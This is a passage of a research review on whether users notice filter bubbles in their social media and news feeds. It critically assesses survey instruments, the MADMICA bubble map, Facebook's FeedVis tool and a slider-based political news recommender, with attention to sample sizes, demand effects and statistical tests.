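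No published study seems to compare people's estimates of the diversity of their own everyday feeds with records of those feeds. *How Personal Characteristics Shape User Exploration of Diverse Movie Recommendations* (2026) comes close. It measured both how varied people found a chatbot's film suggestions and the entropy of the films they chose, but the chosen films may differ in variety from those suggested. Valverde Arcos (2026), in *The TikTok News-Finds-Me Illusion*, proposes to compare what Spaniards aged 18 to 29 report seeing with viewing histories that they donate. The project concerns how much news they see rather than how varied it is, but the same design would work for diversity.

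### What existing surveys measure

The most ambitious recent questionnaire is the Bubblemetrix Index. Opariuc-Dan, Tasențe and Popescu (2026), in *Scroll. Like. Divide. The filter bubble effect on electoral perceptions*, tested it on 451 Romanian Facebook users before an election in the spring of 2025. It has four components, each with eight statements that people rate from 1 ("Not true at all") to 5 ("Completely true"):

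| Component | Example of a statement | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic curation awareness | "My choice to give 'Like' influences what I see next" | 0.77 |
| Source diversity perception | "The content I receive on Facebook is dominated by 2–3 sources" | 0.75 |
| Ideological homogeneity and confirmation bias | "I prefer to interact with posts that don't make me uncomfortable" | 0.80 |
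| Repetitive interaction and engagement | "If a post gets no reactions, I delete or hide it" | 0.83 |

Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently people answer the statements in a scale, and values above 0.7 usually count as acceptable. The team also tested the questions on 54 people, dropped a fifth scale about echo chambers because its statements did not fit together, and ran a factor analysis that supported treating the remaining four scales as parts of one underlying trait. These checks measure only how the answers relate to each other, and people could answer consistently and still be wrong about their feeds. The team did not compare the answers with what Facebook had shown anyone, and recommends that future research do so.

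The sample cannot show how common filter bubbles are either, because the team distributed the survey through social media and direct messages, and only 6.8 per cent of the people who opened it finished.

The main finding is that awareness of the algorithm does not protect people. One of the three groups in the analysis scored high on awareness, but also on confirmation bias and repeated engagement. According to the abstract, this was the largest group, but the published scores imply that it was the smallest, at about 7 per cent of the sample, or roughly 33 people. The scores are standardised, so they must average zero over the whole sample. This group scored between 1.3 and 2 standard deviations above average on all four components, while the other two groups were close to average, which is impossible if the high scorers were half the sample.

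Another possible explanation for the group is that some people tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire, and so could score high on every scale. All four scales rose and fell together, even perceived diversity of sources and ideological homogeneity, which one might expect to move in opposite directions. The finding may still be right, but this survey is weak evidence for it.

Surveys of misconceptions test whether people understand algorithms in general. In *Investigating Algorithmic Misconceptions in a Media Context*, Zarouali, Helberger and de Vreese (2021) asked a representative sample of 2,106 Dutch adults in the summer of 2019 whether five statements, all of which the researchers counted as false, were true: that algorithms in the media work without human influence, are free of bias, can solve every problem in society, reason as critically as humans, and will replace human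 workers in the media. Depending on the statement, between 44 and 64 per cent of people got it wrong. Among people with little education, 68 per cent believed that algorithms are free of bias, against 31 per cent of the highly educated.

These figures probably overstate how many people hold definite false beliefs. Random guessing would make half the answers wrong on average, which is close to the actual results. But guessing doesn't fully explain the errors, because the number of wrong answers varied much more from person to person than it would if everyone had guessed (a standard deviation of 1.75, against 1.12), and some people got nearly everything wrong. A habit of agreeing with statements would also have this effect, since "true" was always the wrong answer. About three-quarters of the people who got all five wrong said they had no source of information about algorithms, which suggests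 that many had no view before the survey.

The last statement was a forecast, and Zarouali and colleagues themselves warned that it might come true. More importantly, none of the five statements concerned the respondent's own feed. A person could answer all of them correctly and still not know that four in five of the articles they read take the same side.

### How a study can produce the answers it is looking for

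Participants may work out what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. Studies of filter bubbles are especially prone to this effect. If a study opens by explaining what a filter bubble is, people may rate their feeds as less diverse before the study has shown them anything about those feeds.

Even a brief description of what people are seeing can change their answers. Zhong and Deng, in *When Personalization Backfires*, showed 200 people identical product reviews, described either as a summary of all reviews or as a selection filtered to suit their preferences. People who thought the reviews had been filtered were less confident in their decisions, because they doubted that the information was complete. The description alone caused this difference, which may have reflected sincere doubt or a demand effect.

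A control group that gets the same introduction but learns nothing about its own feed can separate the effect of the introduction from that of the explanation. Including people with broad feeds also helps, because a general warning should lower everybody's ratings of their feed's diversity, while an informative explanation should lower only the ratings of people who had overestimated it.

The wording of questions can also distort the results. One Bubblemetrix statement is that Facebook shows the person content from the same sources because the algorithm prefers it. Agreement counts as awareness, but the statement assumes both that the feed is repetitive and that the algorithm causes this. A person with a varied feed who rightly disagrees gets a lower awareness score. Repeating a question can be leading too. In the study by Liu, Shivaram and colleagues, people rated diversity, saw a chart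 and then got the same question again, which may have led them to infer that their first answer was wrong.

People can misjudge how much an algorithm has influenced them. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which people worked with an accurate algorithm and a biased one. They said the accurate one had influenced them more, but both had shifted their judgements by the same amount. Asking people whether their feed has narrowed their view may therefore reveal little about whether it has.

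Finally, many experiments last a single session, but feeds change over months. *Toward a recursive process model of problematic short-form video use* argues that the relevant question is whether the diversity of what a person sees declines over time. One session cannot show such a decline, or whether people would notice it. It may not even show that people have learned to judge a feed, because someone who has just looked at a chart with one very tall bar can give a better answer by reading it off the chart. A stricter test would ask participants again a few weeks later, about a new set of articles, before showing them another chart.

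## Does showing what the feed left out make people notice the filtering?

People scrolling through a feed see the posts the software chose, but not the ones it left out. In 2013, two research teams began testing tools that display both. At the University of Saskatchewan, Sayooran Nagulendra and Julita Vassileva drew a map of the topics and friends a filter let through or hid. At the University of Illinois, a team including Motahhare Eslami and Karrie Karahalios showed Facebook users which of their friends' posts had never reached their feed.

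### A map of the bubble

Nagulendra and Vassileva (2015) describe the map and three studies of it in *Providing awareness, explanation and control of personalized filtering*. They built the map into MADMICA, a small social network of their own. Their earlier paper, *Understanding and Controlling the Filter Bubble through Interactive Visualization* (2014), explains that they did not use Facebook because it restricts what data outsiders can collect, and because researchers who don't know how a filter works can hardly visualize its effects convincingly.

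MADMICA's filter is much simpler than Facebook's. People choose a category, such as news or health, for everything they post. For each friend and each category, the software stores a strength between 0 and 1. The strength starts at 1 and changes whenever the person reacts to a post:

New strength = a × old strength + (1 − a) × feedback

Sharing a post counts as feedback of 0.9, commenting as 0.8, liking as 0.7, ignoring as 0.4 and disliking as 0.3. The constant *a* determines how slowly the strength changes. The software shows a friend's posts in a category only while the strength is above 0.4.

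Suppose *a* is 0.8 and a user, Anna, has a strength of 0.42 for her friend Glen's health posts. If she dislikes the next one, the strength falls to 0.8 × 0.42 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.396, and Glen's health posts disappear from her feed. If she ignores it, the strength falls only to 0.416 and they stay. With these values, ignoring posts can bring the strength close to 0.4 but never below it, so the filter hides nothing until the user dislikes something. Nagulendra and Vassileva describe the hidden categories as those a person tends to ignore, which does not quite match the formula.

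A notice beside the feed shows how many posts the filter has hidden and invites people to open the map. The map shows one large circle, the bubble, with smaller circles inside and outside it. In the category view, each small circle is a topic, and only topics inside the bubble appear in the feed. Larger circles represent more posts, and clicking on a circle lists its posts. In the friends view, the circles are people. Anna can select "health" and see that she receives Charlie's posts on the subject but not Glen's. She can drag Glen's circle into the bubble to receive his health posts in future, or drag a friend's circle out to stop receiving theirs.

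The map therefore combines an explanation with user control. It also simplifies the filter in a way that users could easily miss. When the category view covers all friends at once, a topic's position depends on its average strength across them. If Anna's strength for cooking is 0.7 with Alice and 0.2 with Bob, the average is 0.45 and cooking appears inside the bubble, although the filter hides everything Bob posts about it. Anna would have to look at Bob separately to find this out.

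### Can people read the map?

In the first study, five undergraduates from departments such as public health and statistics heard an introduction to MADMICA and the filter bubble problem. They explored the map for about ten minutes and then said aloud what they thought various views of it meant. The researchers judged 68 of 108 remarks about the position of the circles correct (63 per cent), along with 12 of 16 about their size and 4 of 7 about dragging them.

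Nagulendra and Vassileva conclude that most users were aware of the filtering and understood it well. But they counted remarks rather than people, so talkative students influenced the result more than quiet ones. The researchers had also told the students about the filtering just before they saw the map.

In 24 of the 40 incorrect remarks about position, students thought the circles showed what a friend was interested in, rather than which of the friend's posts the filter let through. One thought that dragging a circle inside meant "forcing the friend to take interest on that category." Someone who reads the map this way sees sport outside the bubble, concludes that Charlie does not care about sport, and learns nothing about their own feed. The researchers blamed the menu labels and changed "Friends" to "From Friend(s)". The change was sensible, but they did not compare the old labels with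 the new ones.

In the second study, 326 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, took an online test for a dollar each. Everyone read about MADMICA and filter bubbles, then browsed an invented feed with about 15 posts from five imaginary friends. The filter had hidden about seven more posts. Half the participants, chosen at random, also read a help text before they explored the map.

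All of them then answered 18 questions, six each on awareness, explanation and control. The scores give the average share of correct answers:

| What the questions covered | Without help text | With help text |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Explanation | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Control | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| All 18 questions | 0.70 | 0.81 |

"Awareness" here means that people understood that the map shows which posts the filter let through and which it hid, not that they had noticed any filtering themselves.

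Every score was significantly above 0.5, which the researchers took as evidence of good understanding. People were clearly not just guessing. Each set had two yes-or-no questions and four multiple-choice questions, so guessing would give about 0.33 if the multiple-choice questions had four options each. But 0.5 is only the middle of the scale, and a score of 0.62 means that people answered fewer than four of the six questions correctly on average. With or without the help text, they understood the explanation of the filter least well, and a remedy for filter bubbles depends on that explanation.

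The help text raised all the scores by 0.09 to 0.12. Part of this gain may come from the test itself, because the two yes-or-no questions in each set differed between the groups. People without the text were asked whether the map had a certain function, while people with it judged statements about things the text had just explained, such as what a circle outside the bubble means.

According to the 2015 paper, the map can increase users' awareness of the filter bubble. The online test can't show an increase, because the researchers showed the map to every participant and questioned none of them beforehand. Participants also couldn't have recognised their own bubble, because the feed belonged to nobody. The test does show that most people can learn to read the map in one sitting, particularly with instructions. People have to be able to read the map to learn anything from it, but this is only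 the second of the four steps that the remedy needs.

### Three weeks with a real feed

Only the third study let people look at their own feeds. Eleven graduate students from the researchers' laboratory used MADMICA instead of Facebook to share links for three weeks in March 2013. The categories included research areas, such as user modelling, and general topics, such as news and food.

The software recorded what they did with the map:

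| | Clicks on the map | Circles dragged in | Circles dragged out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 19 | 12 | 4 |
| Week 2 | 28 | 24 | 4 |
| Week 3 | 21 | 19 | 2 |

In the second week, a pop-up window told people about the filtering and the map, and they used the map more, even though they were in a laboratory devoted to such systems. In the third week the researchers turned the pop-up off, and use fell again, though not quite to where it had started. Each person clicked on the map about six times on average over the three weeks.

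Participants dragged circles into the bubble 55 times and out of it only 10 times. Nagulendra and Vassileva interpret this as people counteracting the filter. It is the most encouraging result of the three studies, because people saw what they were missing and asked for more of it. But the hidden posts were links that colleagues had chosen for each other, so letting them in had little downside and might help with work. On Facebook, the posts outside the bubble might be adverts for a cousin's business or arguments about immigration, which people may be less willing to let in. Most of the circles dragged out belonged to one very active member, whom some of the others probably regarded as a spammer.

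Payment may also have affected how participants behaved. They divided $600 according to a score, so they were in effect paid for posting more and for having higher strengths stored for them in their friends' filters. Dragging a colleague's circle into the bubble may have raised that colleague's score.

Average trust in the system rose from 6.0 out of 10 before people used the map to 7.5 afterwards, and to 7.8 once they had seen the hidden posts. The map may have caused this, but the filter was also learning during those weeks, and ten of the eleven participants said the posts became more interesting. The participants were also rating a system built in their own laboratory. Even a real gain in trust might not help against filter bubbles, because people who trust a filter more may check it less.

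All eleven preferred the category view to the friends view, including one who said they had never used the map and three who had never used the friends view. The researchers suggest that the category view benefited from being first in the menu, and that people find it easier to say which topics interest them than whose posts about films they want to read. However, the friends view can show people that their feed is narrow in viewpoint, which a list of topics does not, even though the map has no information about viewpoints. For example, Anna might select politics and find that the friends outside her bubble all vote for the other party. None of the eleven guessed that the filter depended partly on who had posted a message. Eight thought it relied on their own reactions, and three thought it went by topic.

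Nagulendra and Vassileva acknowledge that their field study was too small and too short, and that its participants were too similar. The study also lacked a good measure of whether the map made people notice the filtering. They could have withheld the map from half the group, asked everyone what share of the posts on each topic the filter was hiding, and checked the answers against MADMICA's records.

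### What Facebook had hidden

For *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015) recruited 40 Facebook users aged 18 to 64 in and around Champaign, Illinois, and worked with their real feeds. They chose a group that roughly matched the American population in gender, age, ethnicity and socioeconomic status, although about half worked or studied at the university. The interviews took place between April and November 2013, according to Social Science Space.

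Unlike the Saskatchewan researchers, the team found out what people knew before telling them anything. The interviewers asked participants whether a post would appear in their feed if an imaginary friend, Sarah, shared it with all her friends. Twenty-five of the 40 (62.5 per cent) did not know that Facebook left anything out. They believed they missed posts only because they scrolled too fast or visited too rarely.

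The other fifteen had mostly worked it out for themselves. Twelve had noticed that some friends appeared far more often than others, and seven reasoned that Facebook had too much material to show all of it. Only three had heard about it from other people or the news. The people who knew about the filtering opened Facebook an average of 27 times a day, compared with 7 for those who did not. Everyone who managed a Facebook page or group knew, probably because Facebook shows managers how many people each post reaches.

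Years on Facebook, number of friends and the proportion of posts that Facebook hid made no noticeable difference to whether people realised that posts were missing. Eslami and colleagues conclude that seeing a filtered feed is not enough to teach people about the filter, and that they have to use the feed actively, for example by posting or changing settings. The cause could also run the other way, since people who know about the filter have more reason to change the settings.

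The interviewers then opened FeedVis, a tool that collected up to a week of posts from each participant's friends and displayed them in two columns. The left column contained everything the friends had posted, and the right column contained only the posts Facebook had included in the feed. Posts that appeared in both had a blue background and hidden posts had a white one, so the omissions stood out as gaps. Both columns listed the newest posts first, so FeedVis showed people which posts were missing but not which ones Facebook had moved to the top.

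A second view sorted friends by the share of their posts that appeared in the feed. "Rarely shown" friends had at most 10 per cent of their posts in the feed, and "mostly shown" friends had at least 90 per cent. Two more views let people move friends and posts to where they thought each belonged.

Fifteen of the 25 people who had not known about the filter were very surprised, and one compared the experience to waking up in the film *The Matrix*. Nineteen of the 40 participants were dissatisfied or angry, including some who had known about the filter. They minded most when Facebook hid posts from relatives and close friends. Nine thought Facebook had no right to decide what they should see.

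FeedVis also corrected participants' mistaken beliefs about friends whose posts the software had filtered out. Seven participants had thought that certain friends never posted, and a few had thought that friends had left Facebook. Some had concluded that a friend was deliberately hiding posts from them because the two were not close enough. Others believed that friends had dropped them over political disagreements.

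This is the best evidence in either project that showing people what their feed left out makes their beliefs more accurate. These users had held a specific belief about what was missing ("she never posts"), and the record showed that it was false, so no questionnaire about awareness was needed to establish the change.

The anger often faded during the session. Twenty-one people came to appreciate the filter, because many hidden posts were birthday greetings or comments between people they hardly knew. When they could rearrange the results, they moved 43 per cent of their friends to a different group but only 17 per cent of the posts, three or four of the twenty they saw. Someone may want to see more from a brother without missing any particular post of his. A display organised by friend will therefore make the same filter look much worse than one organised by post.

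Neither display shows whether the feed was narrow. Suppose someone's friends wrote 50 posts about guns and 50 about cooking, and Facebook hid half of each. FeedVis would show 50 missing posts, which might come as a shock, but exposure diversity would be unchanged. If Facebook had instead hidden all 50 posts about cooking and none about guns, FeedVis would still show 50 missing posts, but the feed would have lost a whole subject. FeedVis did not sort posts by topic or viewpoint, and the interviewers did not ask people to estimate how varied their feeds were. Participants learned that Facebook filtered their feeds and which posts from certain friends it had hidden, but it is unknown whether they became better at judging their own bubbles.

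### Two to six months later

The team emailed the participants two to six months after the interviews, and 30 of the 40 replied. Twenty-one said they had started trying to influence what they saw. Thirteen of them used Facebook's settings for the first time, most often to sort posts by "Most Recent". Ten changed how they dealt with friends, for example by liking posts more selectively or visiting someone's page so that person would appear in the feed again. Three used Facebook less, including one who quit because she felt she had been "lied to."

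These settings already existed. In the University of Illinois' *Uncovering online algorithms* (2015), Karahalios said that people did not use such controls because they were hidden. One session with FeedVis seems to have prompted at least some of the thirteen to look for them.

These numbers are uncertain, however. In the email, Eslami and colleagues asked whether people had changed anything "in light of what you learned in our study" and gave examples, including a switch to "Most Recent", which was then the change people reported most often. Nobody checked what people had done, and there was no control group. The researchers write that 83 per cent of those who replied had changed their behaviour, but also that nine of the 30 who replied reported no change, which would make it 70 per cent. If the ten people who never replied had changed nothing either, the figure for the whole group would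 be just over half.

Satisfaction with the feed held up better than the first reactions suggested. Of the 30 people, 24 were as satisfied as before or more so. The other six were less satisfied, partly because they now worried about what they were missing. One person who had not known about the filter felt "less snubbed" when her posts got few responses, because she now understood that many of her friends had never seen them. The result gives companies some reason to expect that they won't lose users by revealing their filters.

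The result is harder to interpret for filter bubbles because Eslami and colleagues counted actions that may affect them differently as trying to influence the feed. Sorting by "Most Recent" removes the software's selection and shows people more of what their friends post, while liking posts more carefully, so that the software learns their tastes better, may narrow their feed.

### How many people know that software orders their feed?

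The figure of 62.5 per cent comes from 40 people in one part of Illinois in 2013. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. *The Ranking Effect* (2025), a study of Reddit, still cites the figure as evidence that users are often unaware of ranking.

Larger surveys have mostly asked whether people understand their feed, rather than whether they know it is filtered. Meyer (2018) reported in *Fortune* that 53 per cent of adult American Facebook users surveyed by the Pew Research Center in the early summer of 2018 did not feel they understood why certain posts appeared in their feed and others did not. About a fifth said they did not understand it at all well. The Benton Institute's *Many Facebook users don't understand how the site's news feed works* adds that only 38 per cent of users aged 50 and over reported a good understanding.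 But Pew's question mentions that Facebook leaves some posts out, so it can't show how many people had been unaware of this. Someone who first heard of the filter from the interviewer could also answer that they did not understand it.

Nieman Lab reported on a later, more relevant survey in which 70.5 per cent of Twitter users knew that algorithms determine which news stories appear on Facebook, compared with 54 per cent of people who did not use Twitter. The other 29.5 per cent of Twitter users and 46 per cent of non-users were unaware or unsure of this, although Facebook had never kept it secret.

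In a 2025 survey by the consumer group Euroconsumers, which the Lisbon Council summarises, 42 per cent of 12- to 17-year-olds in Belgium, Italy, Poland, Portugal and Spain said that they did not notice algorithms shaping their feeds. They may still have known about the algorithms, since a teenager can know that TikTok chooses the videos without thinking about it while watching. In the same survey, 56 per cent worried that platforms control their experience, and 68 per cent wanted more control over their feeds.

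Adults seem to be in a similar position. Cybersmile's *Forced Feed 2026* (2026) reports on a nationally representative survey of 2,000 people in which many felt unaware of how algorithms decide what they see, and a majority wanted more insight and control. Decision Marketing's *Social media fans direct algorithms to a different beat* gives a much more encouraging result, reporting that 94 per cent of regular users had done something to manage what their feeds showed them. However, that survey comes from a marketing consultancy, and "something" could range from redesigning a feed to muting an acquaintance.

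These surveys do not form a trend, because their questions and participants differed. Still, everyone Xie and Qi interviewed had noticed the repetition in their feed, so awareness has probably grown since 2013. If most people now know that software selects their posts, a tool that reveals only this will surprise fewer of them than FeedVis did. It would have to show them what is missing from their own feed, which they still don't know.

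### What has changed since

Nobody seems to have repeated either project with a control group. Later designers have tended to display the system's model of a person instead of what it left out. In *NewsViz*, for example, Kunkel, Schwenger and Ziegler (2020) drew a news reader's interest profile as a treemap, a rectangle divided into smaller ones for each interest, and let the reader adjust it. They also hoped to reduce the risk of filter bubbles, but a large rectangle for sport does not show which articles about other subjects the reader missed.

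The comparison in FeedVis has also become harder to define. In 2013 the Illinois team could treat everything posted by a person's friends and followed pages as the complete feed. Facebook now adds posts from strangers, and it has too many to choose from for anyone to scroll through them all. The comparison is still possible on X, where the browser extension in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment recorded both the algorithmic and the chronological feed. A new version of FeedVis could use this data, but the researchers collected it to measure the feeds, not to see how users would react to the difference.

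Oeldorf-Hirsch, Romann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploring social media users' experiences with algorithmic transparency cues* that Instagram and LinkedIn, among others, now give reasons why they recommend certain posts. Labels on individual recommended posts would not have told the woman in Illinois that her friend had been posting all along.

More knowledge may not lead to more action, either. *When knowing more means doing less* (2025), a survey of young American adults, found that those who knew more about algorithms worried more about misinformation and filter bubbles but did less. This seems to contradict the FeedVis follow-up, but both could be right, because discovering that a brother's posts are missing gives people something specific to act on, unlike general knowledge of how algorithms work. *The Ranking Effect* similarly suggests that early explanations of Facebook's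 feed had limited benefits because they were often too generic or had too little to do with the individual user.

The Reddit study also found that rank strongly influenced which posts participants chose from r/popular, a Reddit page that ranks posts from across the site, though they seldom gave rank as a reason. Neither the map nor FeedVis could have revealed this effect. Showing participants the posts that the page left out would not have corrected it, because the posts they neglected were already on the page, further down.

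## Does showing people their inferred topics and political lean reveal the bubble?

Liu and colleagues built a political news recommender that, unlike the map and FeedVis, displays viewpoints. It shows readers which topics it favours for them and how liberal or conservative its selection is on each topic, and it lets them change both. The team ran its experiment between September and December 2021 and published it in 2024, so the study is older than the version posted in July 2026 suggests. In the abstract, they write that the transparent approach "helped users realize that they were in a filter bubble". This is probably the most direct claim that the remedy works, but the results support only part of it.

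### How the recommender works

The team started with 40,000 American news articles from 41 sources, collected between September 2019 and August 2020. Each article covered at least one of 11 topics: abortion, the environment, foreign policy, guns, healthcare, immigration, LGBTQIA issues, racism, taxes, trade and welfare. Each also had a viewpoint rating from −2 (extremely liberal) to +2 (extremely conservative). The ratings came from AllSides, a company best known for rating whole outlets, so an article's rating may reflect its publisher more than its text. The collection had 8,000 articles for each of the five ratings, so any political slant in what a person saw came from how the articles were selected.

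The participants were American voters from Amazon Mechanical Turk who had passed a short test of political knowledge. Before reading anything, they rated their interest in each topic and their agreement with a statement about it, such as "Gun laws should be stricter than they are today." These answers became their starting profile, so people had stated most of it themselves, whereas a commercial feed has to infer it from behaviour.

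The system also included a text model, which used the words in an article to predict whether the person would up-vote it. To train this model, the team invented some votes. If someone was strongly liberal on abortion, the software treated 25 strongly liberal articles on the subject as liked and 25 strongly conservative ones as disliked. People with firm views therefore began in a bubble that the researchers had created.

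The software ranked articles by combining the text model with the profile:

Score = 0.4 × predicted chance of an up-vote + 0.6 × (topic match + viewpoint match) ÷ 2

Each match is a cosine similarity, which compares the person's 11 numbers with the article's. It is 1 when the two sets are in the same proportions, 0 when they have nothing in common, and −1 when they are exactly opposed.

Suppose a reader cares equally about guns and taxes, has no other interests, and is strongly liberal on both. An article about guns alone has a topic match of 0.71. Its viewpoint match is also 0.71 if the article is liberal, but −0.71 if it is conservative. If the text model gives both versions a 0.6 chance of an up-vote, the liberal article scores 0.24 + 0.42 = 0.66, and the conservative one scores 0.24 + 0 = 0.24. Even if the model gave the conservative article a 1.0 chance of an up-vote, its score would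 rise only to 0.40.

Each vote retrained the text model, but only the sliders could change the profile. The 51 people in the comparison group had no sliders, so their questionnaire answers still determined 60 per cent of the formula after their last article. Liu and colleagues describe this version as a traditional recommender, although in most real ones a person's behaviour can change everything the system infers about them.

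The other 51 people had two sliders for each topic. One showed the average viewpoint of the topic's articles among the 200 highest-ranked, and the other showed the topic's share of those 200. When someone moved a slider, the software searched for profile numbers that would produce the requested average or share, then reranked the articles and updated the display. The slider page opened after every five articles and after three down-votes in a row, and people could also open it at any time. Everyone voted on 30 articles, which took about an hour.

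### Did people notice the bubble?

Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that they had seen diverse articles. Both groups agreed, and their ratings were similar. The diversity of viewpoints in their recommendations had fallen by almost the same amount in each group, so the slider group had no obvious reason to be more satisfied. If the sliders had revealed how narrow the selection was, people who had looked at them repeatedly should have given lower ratings than people who had never seen them.

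Agreement ratings did fall substantially in the comparison group after the team showed these people a bar chart of the viewpoints of the articles they had received and asked the same question again. The slider group never saw the chart.

The evidence of awareness therefore comes from people who had used the ordinary interface, and from a display with no topics, ranking criteria or controls. The chart may well have helped people recognise a narrow selection by showing them what they had received, but it didn't explain why the software had chosen it.

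Even this result needs a further check, because no group answered twice without seeing a chart. Such a group would have shown how much answering a second time lowered the ratings by itself. The team also did not report whether each person's new rating was closer than the first to the measured diversity of their articles. It has published its survey and interaction data, so someone could test whether ratings fell most among the people with the narrowest selections.

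A chart might reveal a bubble that the sliders did not, because each viewpoint slider showed an average. A slider in the middle for guns could mean 20 centrist articles, or 10 extremely liberal ones and 10 extremely conservative ones. A bar chart makes the difference obvious. The slider page also listed 11 topics, which may have made the selection look varied even when most of the articles took the same side.

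The slider group agreed much more strongly than the comparison group that the study had taught them how news recommenders work. They had been given more to learn from, but the team did not test what they knew. They enjoyed the system less, even though they tended to up-vote more of their articles. Liu and colleagues suggest that the sliders were tiring to use, or encouraged people to explore articles they then found unpleasant.

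### What people did with the sliders

The team measured extremeness as the average distance of the top 200 articles from the political centre, on a scale from 0 to 2. It fell by 0.20 in the slider group and by 0.08 in the comparison group. The picture changes when participants are divided into thirds by how extreme their recommendations were at the start:

| Extremeness at the start | Change with sliders | Change without sliders |
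|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −0.20 | −0.08 |
| Lowest third | +0.15 | −0.12 |
| Middle third | −0.43 | −0.12 |
| Highest third | −0.40 | −0.01 |

Among people who had sliders, those who began with moderate news moved towards the extremes, and everyone else moved away from the extremes. Liu and colleagues suggest that people may look for a "sweet spot" of extremeness.

But people who moved the sliders at random would produce much the same pattern, because someone who starts near 0 or 2 has little room to move except toward the middle. The comparison group would show less of this effect because its members had no direct way to make large changes. A better test of the sweet spot would start people at random settings and see whether each person returned to the same level.

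Other people may have been correcting the system's mistakes. The first recommendations leaned liberal, even though the participants included 47 Republicans and only 35 Democrats. The average viewpoint was −1.9 in the most liberal third and −1.0 in the middle third, but only +0.9 in the most conservative third. The team labelled the first two thirds "strong liberal" and "liberal", yet those two groups must have included at least 13 Republicans. Liu and colleagues suggest that the Republicans in their sample held unusually liberal views, or that opinion had shifted since the Pew Research Center wrote the original survey in 2017.

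Another possible explanation is the wording of the questionnaire. Agreement was the liberal answer to nearly all of its statements, so people who tend to agree with whatever they read would have received a profile more liberal than their views. Suppose a Republican found the slider for guns far to the left and dragged it towards the centre. The selection would become less extreme, which would count as an improvement in the study, but the person would only have been correcting an error in their profile. The slider group's average viewpoint did move 0.29 points in the conservative direction, while the comparison group's moved 0.10 points in the liberal direction. Such corrections could account for part of the difference.

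If so, the sliders were useful for something other than escaping a bubble. People can easily spot a wrong profile because they know their own opinions, but they don't know which articles they never received.

### How news can become more centrist and less diverse

On the entropy scale from 0 to 1, diversity of viewpoints fell by 0.17 in the slider group and 0.16 in the comparison group. It may seem odd that a selection can lose extreme articles and variety at the same time, but an invented example shows how this happens:

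| | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | Extremeness | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1.5 | 0.84 |
| After | 0 | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.38 |

The reader started with 100 articles, half of them extremely liberal, and ended with 70 moderately liberal and 30 centrist ones. The average moved slightly towards the centre, from −0.9 to −0.7, and extremeness fell by more than half, but the reader also lost all 20 conservative articles. This is progress if the problem was the tone of the news, but not if it was the absence of the other side, which matters more for a filter bubble.

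The sliders made this outcome likely because people couldn't use them to ask for a mixture of views. A person who wanted to hear both sides on guns could only request an average political lean near zero, which the software could satisfy with centrist articles alone. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their interface lets people be liberal on one topic and conservative on another, but may reduce variety within a topic.

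Pilot, the Bluesky feed described earlier, had the same gap. Goyal and colleagues found that none of its many controls let people specify the makeup of the whole feed. "It's very hard to express that hey, I want more diversity," one participant said, because all they could do was add more keywords. Another wanted about a tenth of the feed to ignore their instructions. A slider for the spread of viewpoints, rather than their average, would let people ask for more diversity.

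Diversity also fell in the comparison group, which the sliders cannot explain. The most likely cause is the text model, which learned from votes. Someone who up-votes three articles that all call a tax a "burden" will receive more articles with similar vocabulary, and these will often come from the same political side. People's own tastes may also explain some of the decline. *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* explores this possibility with simulated users. When the researchers made these users respond more positively to recommendations, diversity fell more slowly than it did with a different algorithm and the original users. A person's behaviour can therefore matter more than the choice of algorithm.

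Simulations had also led the team to expect that the comparison group's news would become more extreme. Zhang, Zhu and Caverlee (2023), in *Evolution of Filter Bubbles and Polarization in News Recommendation*, simulated readers of 40,000 political articles and found that the recommender rapidly exposed them to more extreme ones. In the experiment with real people, the comparison group, which had no sliders, saw slightly less extreme news over time. An hour with a mostly fixed profile is a poor test of a prediction about repeated, long-term use, but the difference is a reason not to assume that real readers' news will change as it does in simulations.

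### How strong is the evidence?

The fall was 0.20 with sliders and 0.08 without, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.103). The evidence that the sliders changed extremeness comes from the separate results for each third of participants, where the p-values were 0.034 for people who began low, 0.023 for medium and 0.024 for high.

These values are less convincing than they look. The team made four comparisons for each measure, one for all participants and one for each third. Making more comparisons raises the chance that one will reach 0.05 by luck, so the team also applied a stricter threshold of 0.0125 (0.05 divided by four). None of the three results meets it, and neither does any of the study's 16 comparisons between the groups, which also covered average viewpoint, diversity and the share of articles that people up-voted.

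The comparisons were also one-tailed, meaning they tested for a difference in only one direction. This halves the p-value, and is reasonable if researchers predicted the direction in advance. Liu and colleagues predicted that some slider users would move towards the extremes and others away from them, but they did not predict how this would depend on where people started. A two-tailed test would have been safer. It would double the three p-values to 0.068, 0.046 and 0.048, so the finding about people who began with moderate news would miss even the ordinary threshold of 0.05. Within the slider group, the rise of 0.15 among those people was also not distinguishable from zero.

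Luck alone probably does not explain all of these results. Even with two-tailed tests, three of the 16 comparisons would have p-values below 0.05, and chance would produce about one on average. The tests overlap, because a person whose average viewpoint changes will usually change in extremeness as well. The sliders were meant to change the recommendations, so it would be surprising if they had no effect. It is uncertain which direction people move them in and how far.

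Each third contained about 34 people, about 17 per group, so a few enthusiastic slider users could have shifted an average considerably. The team had also removed 44 of the original 146 participants for failing attention checks hidden in science articles. Most of them had presumably clicked without reading, so removing them was sensible, but if the checks removed different kinds of people from the two groups, the groups were no longer as comparable as random assignment would make them.

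The best-supported result, and the least favourable to the remedy, is that diversity fell significantly both among people who could see and change their profile with sliders (p = 0.001) and among those who could not (p < 0.001). The averages don't suggest that the sliders helped, although a study of this size would usually miss a small effect on diversity.

The setting also limits how far the results apply to everyday reading. Participants received $15 for an hour with articles at least a year old. They had little reason to care about missing a story, no time to grow bored with a selection, and no chance to return to the sliders a week later.

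### Separating transparency from control

Unlike the comparison group, members of the slider group saw a description of their recommendations, could change them, and stopped every few articles to think about both. If they had behaved better or worse, nobody could have known which difference was responsible. For example, they may have enjoyed the system less because the display unsettled them, or because adjusting 22 sliders is tedious.

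An experiment that separated transparency from user control would need four groups:

| | Cannot change the selection | Can change the selection |
|---|---|---|
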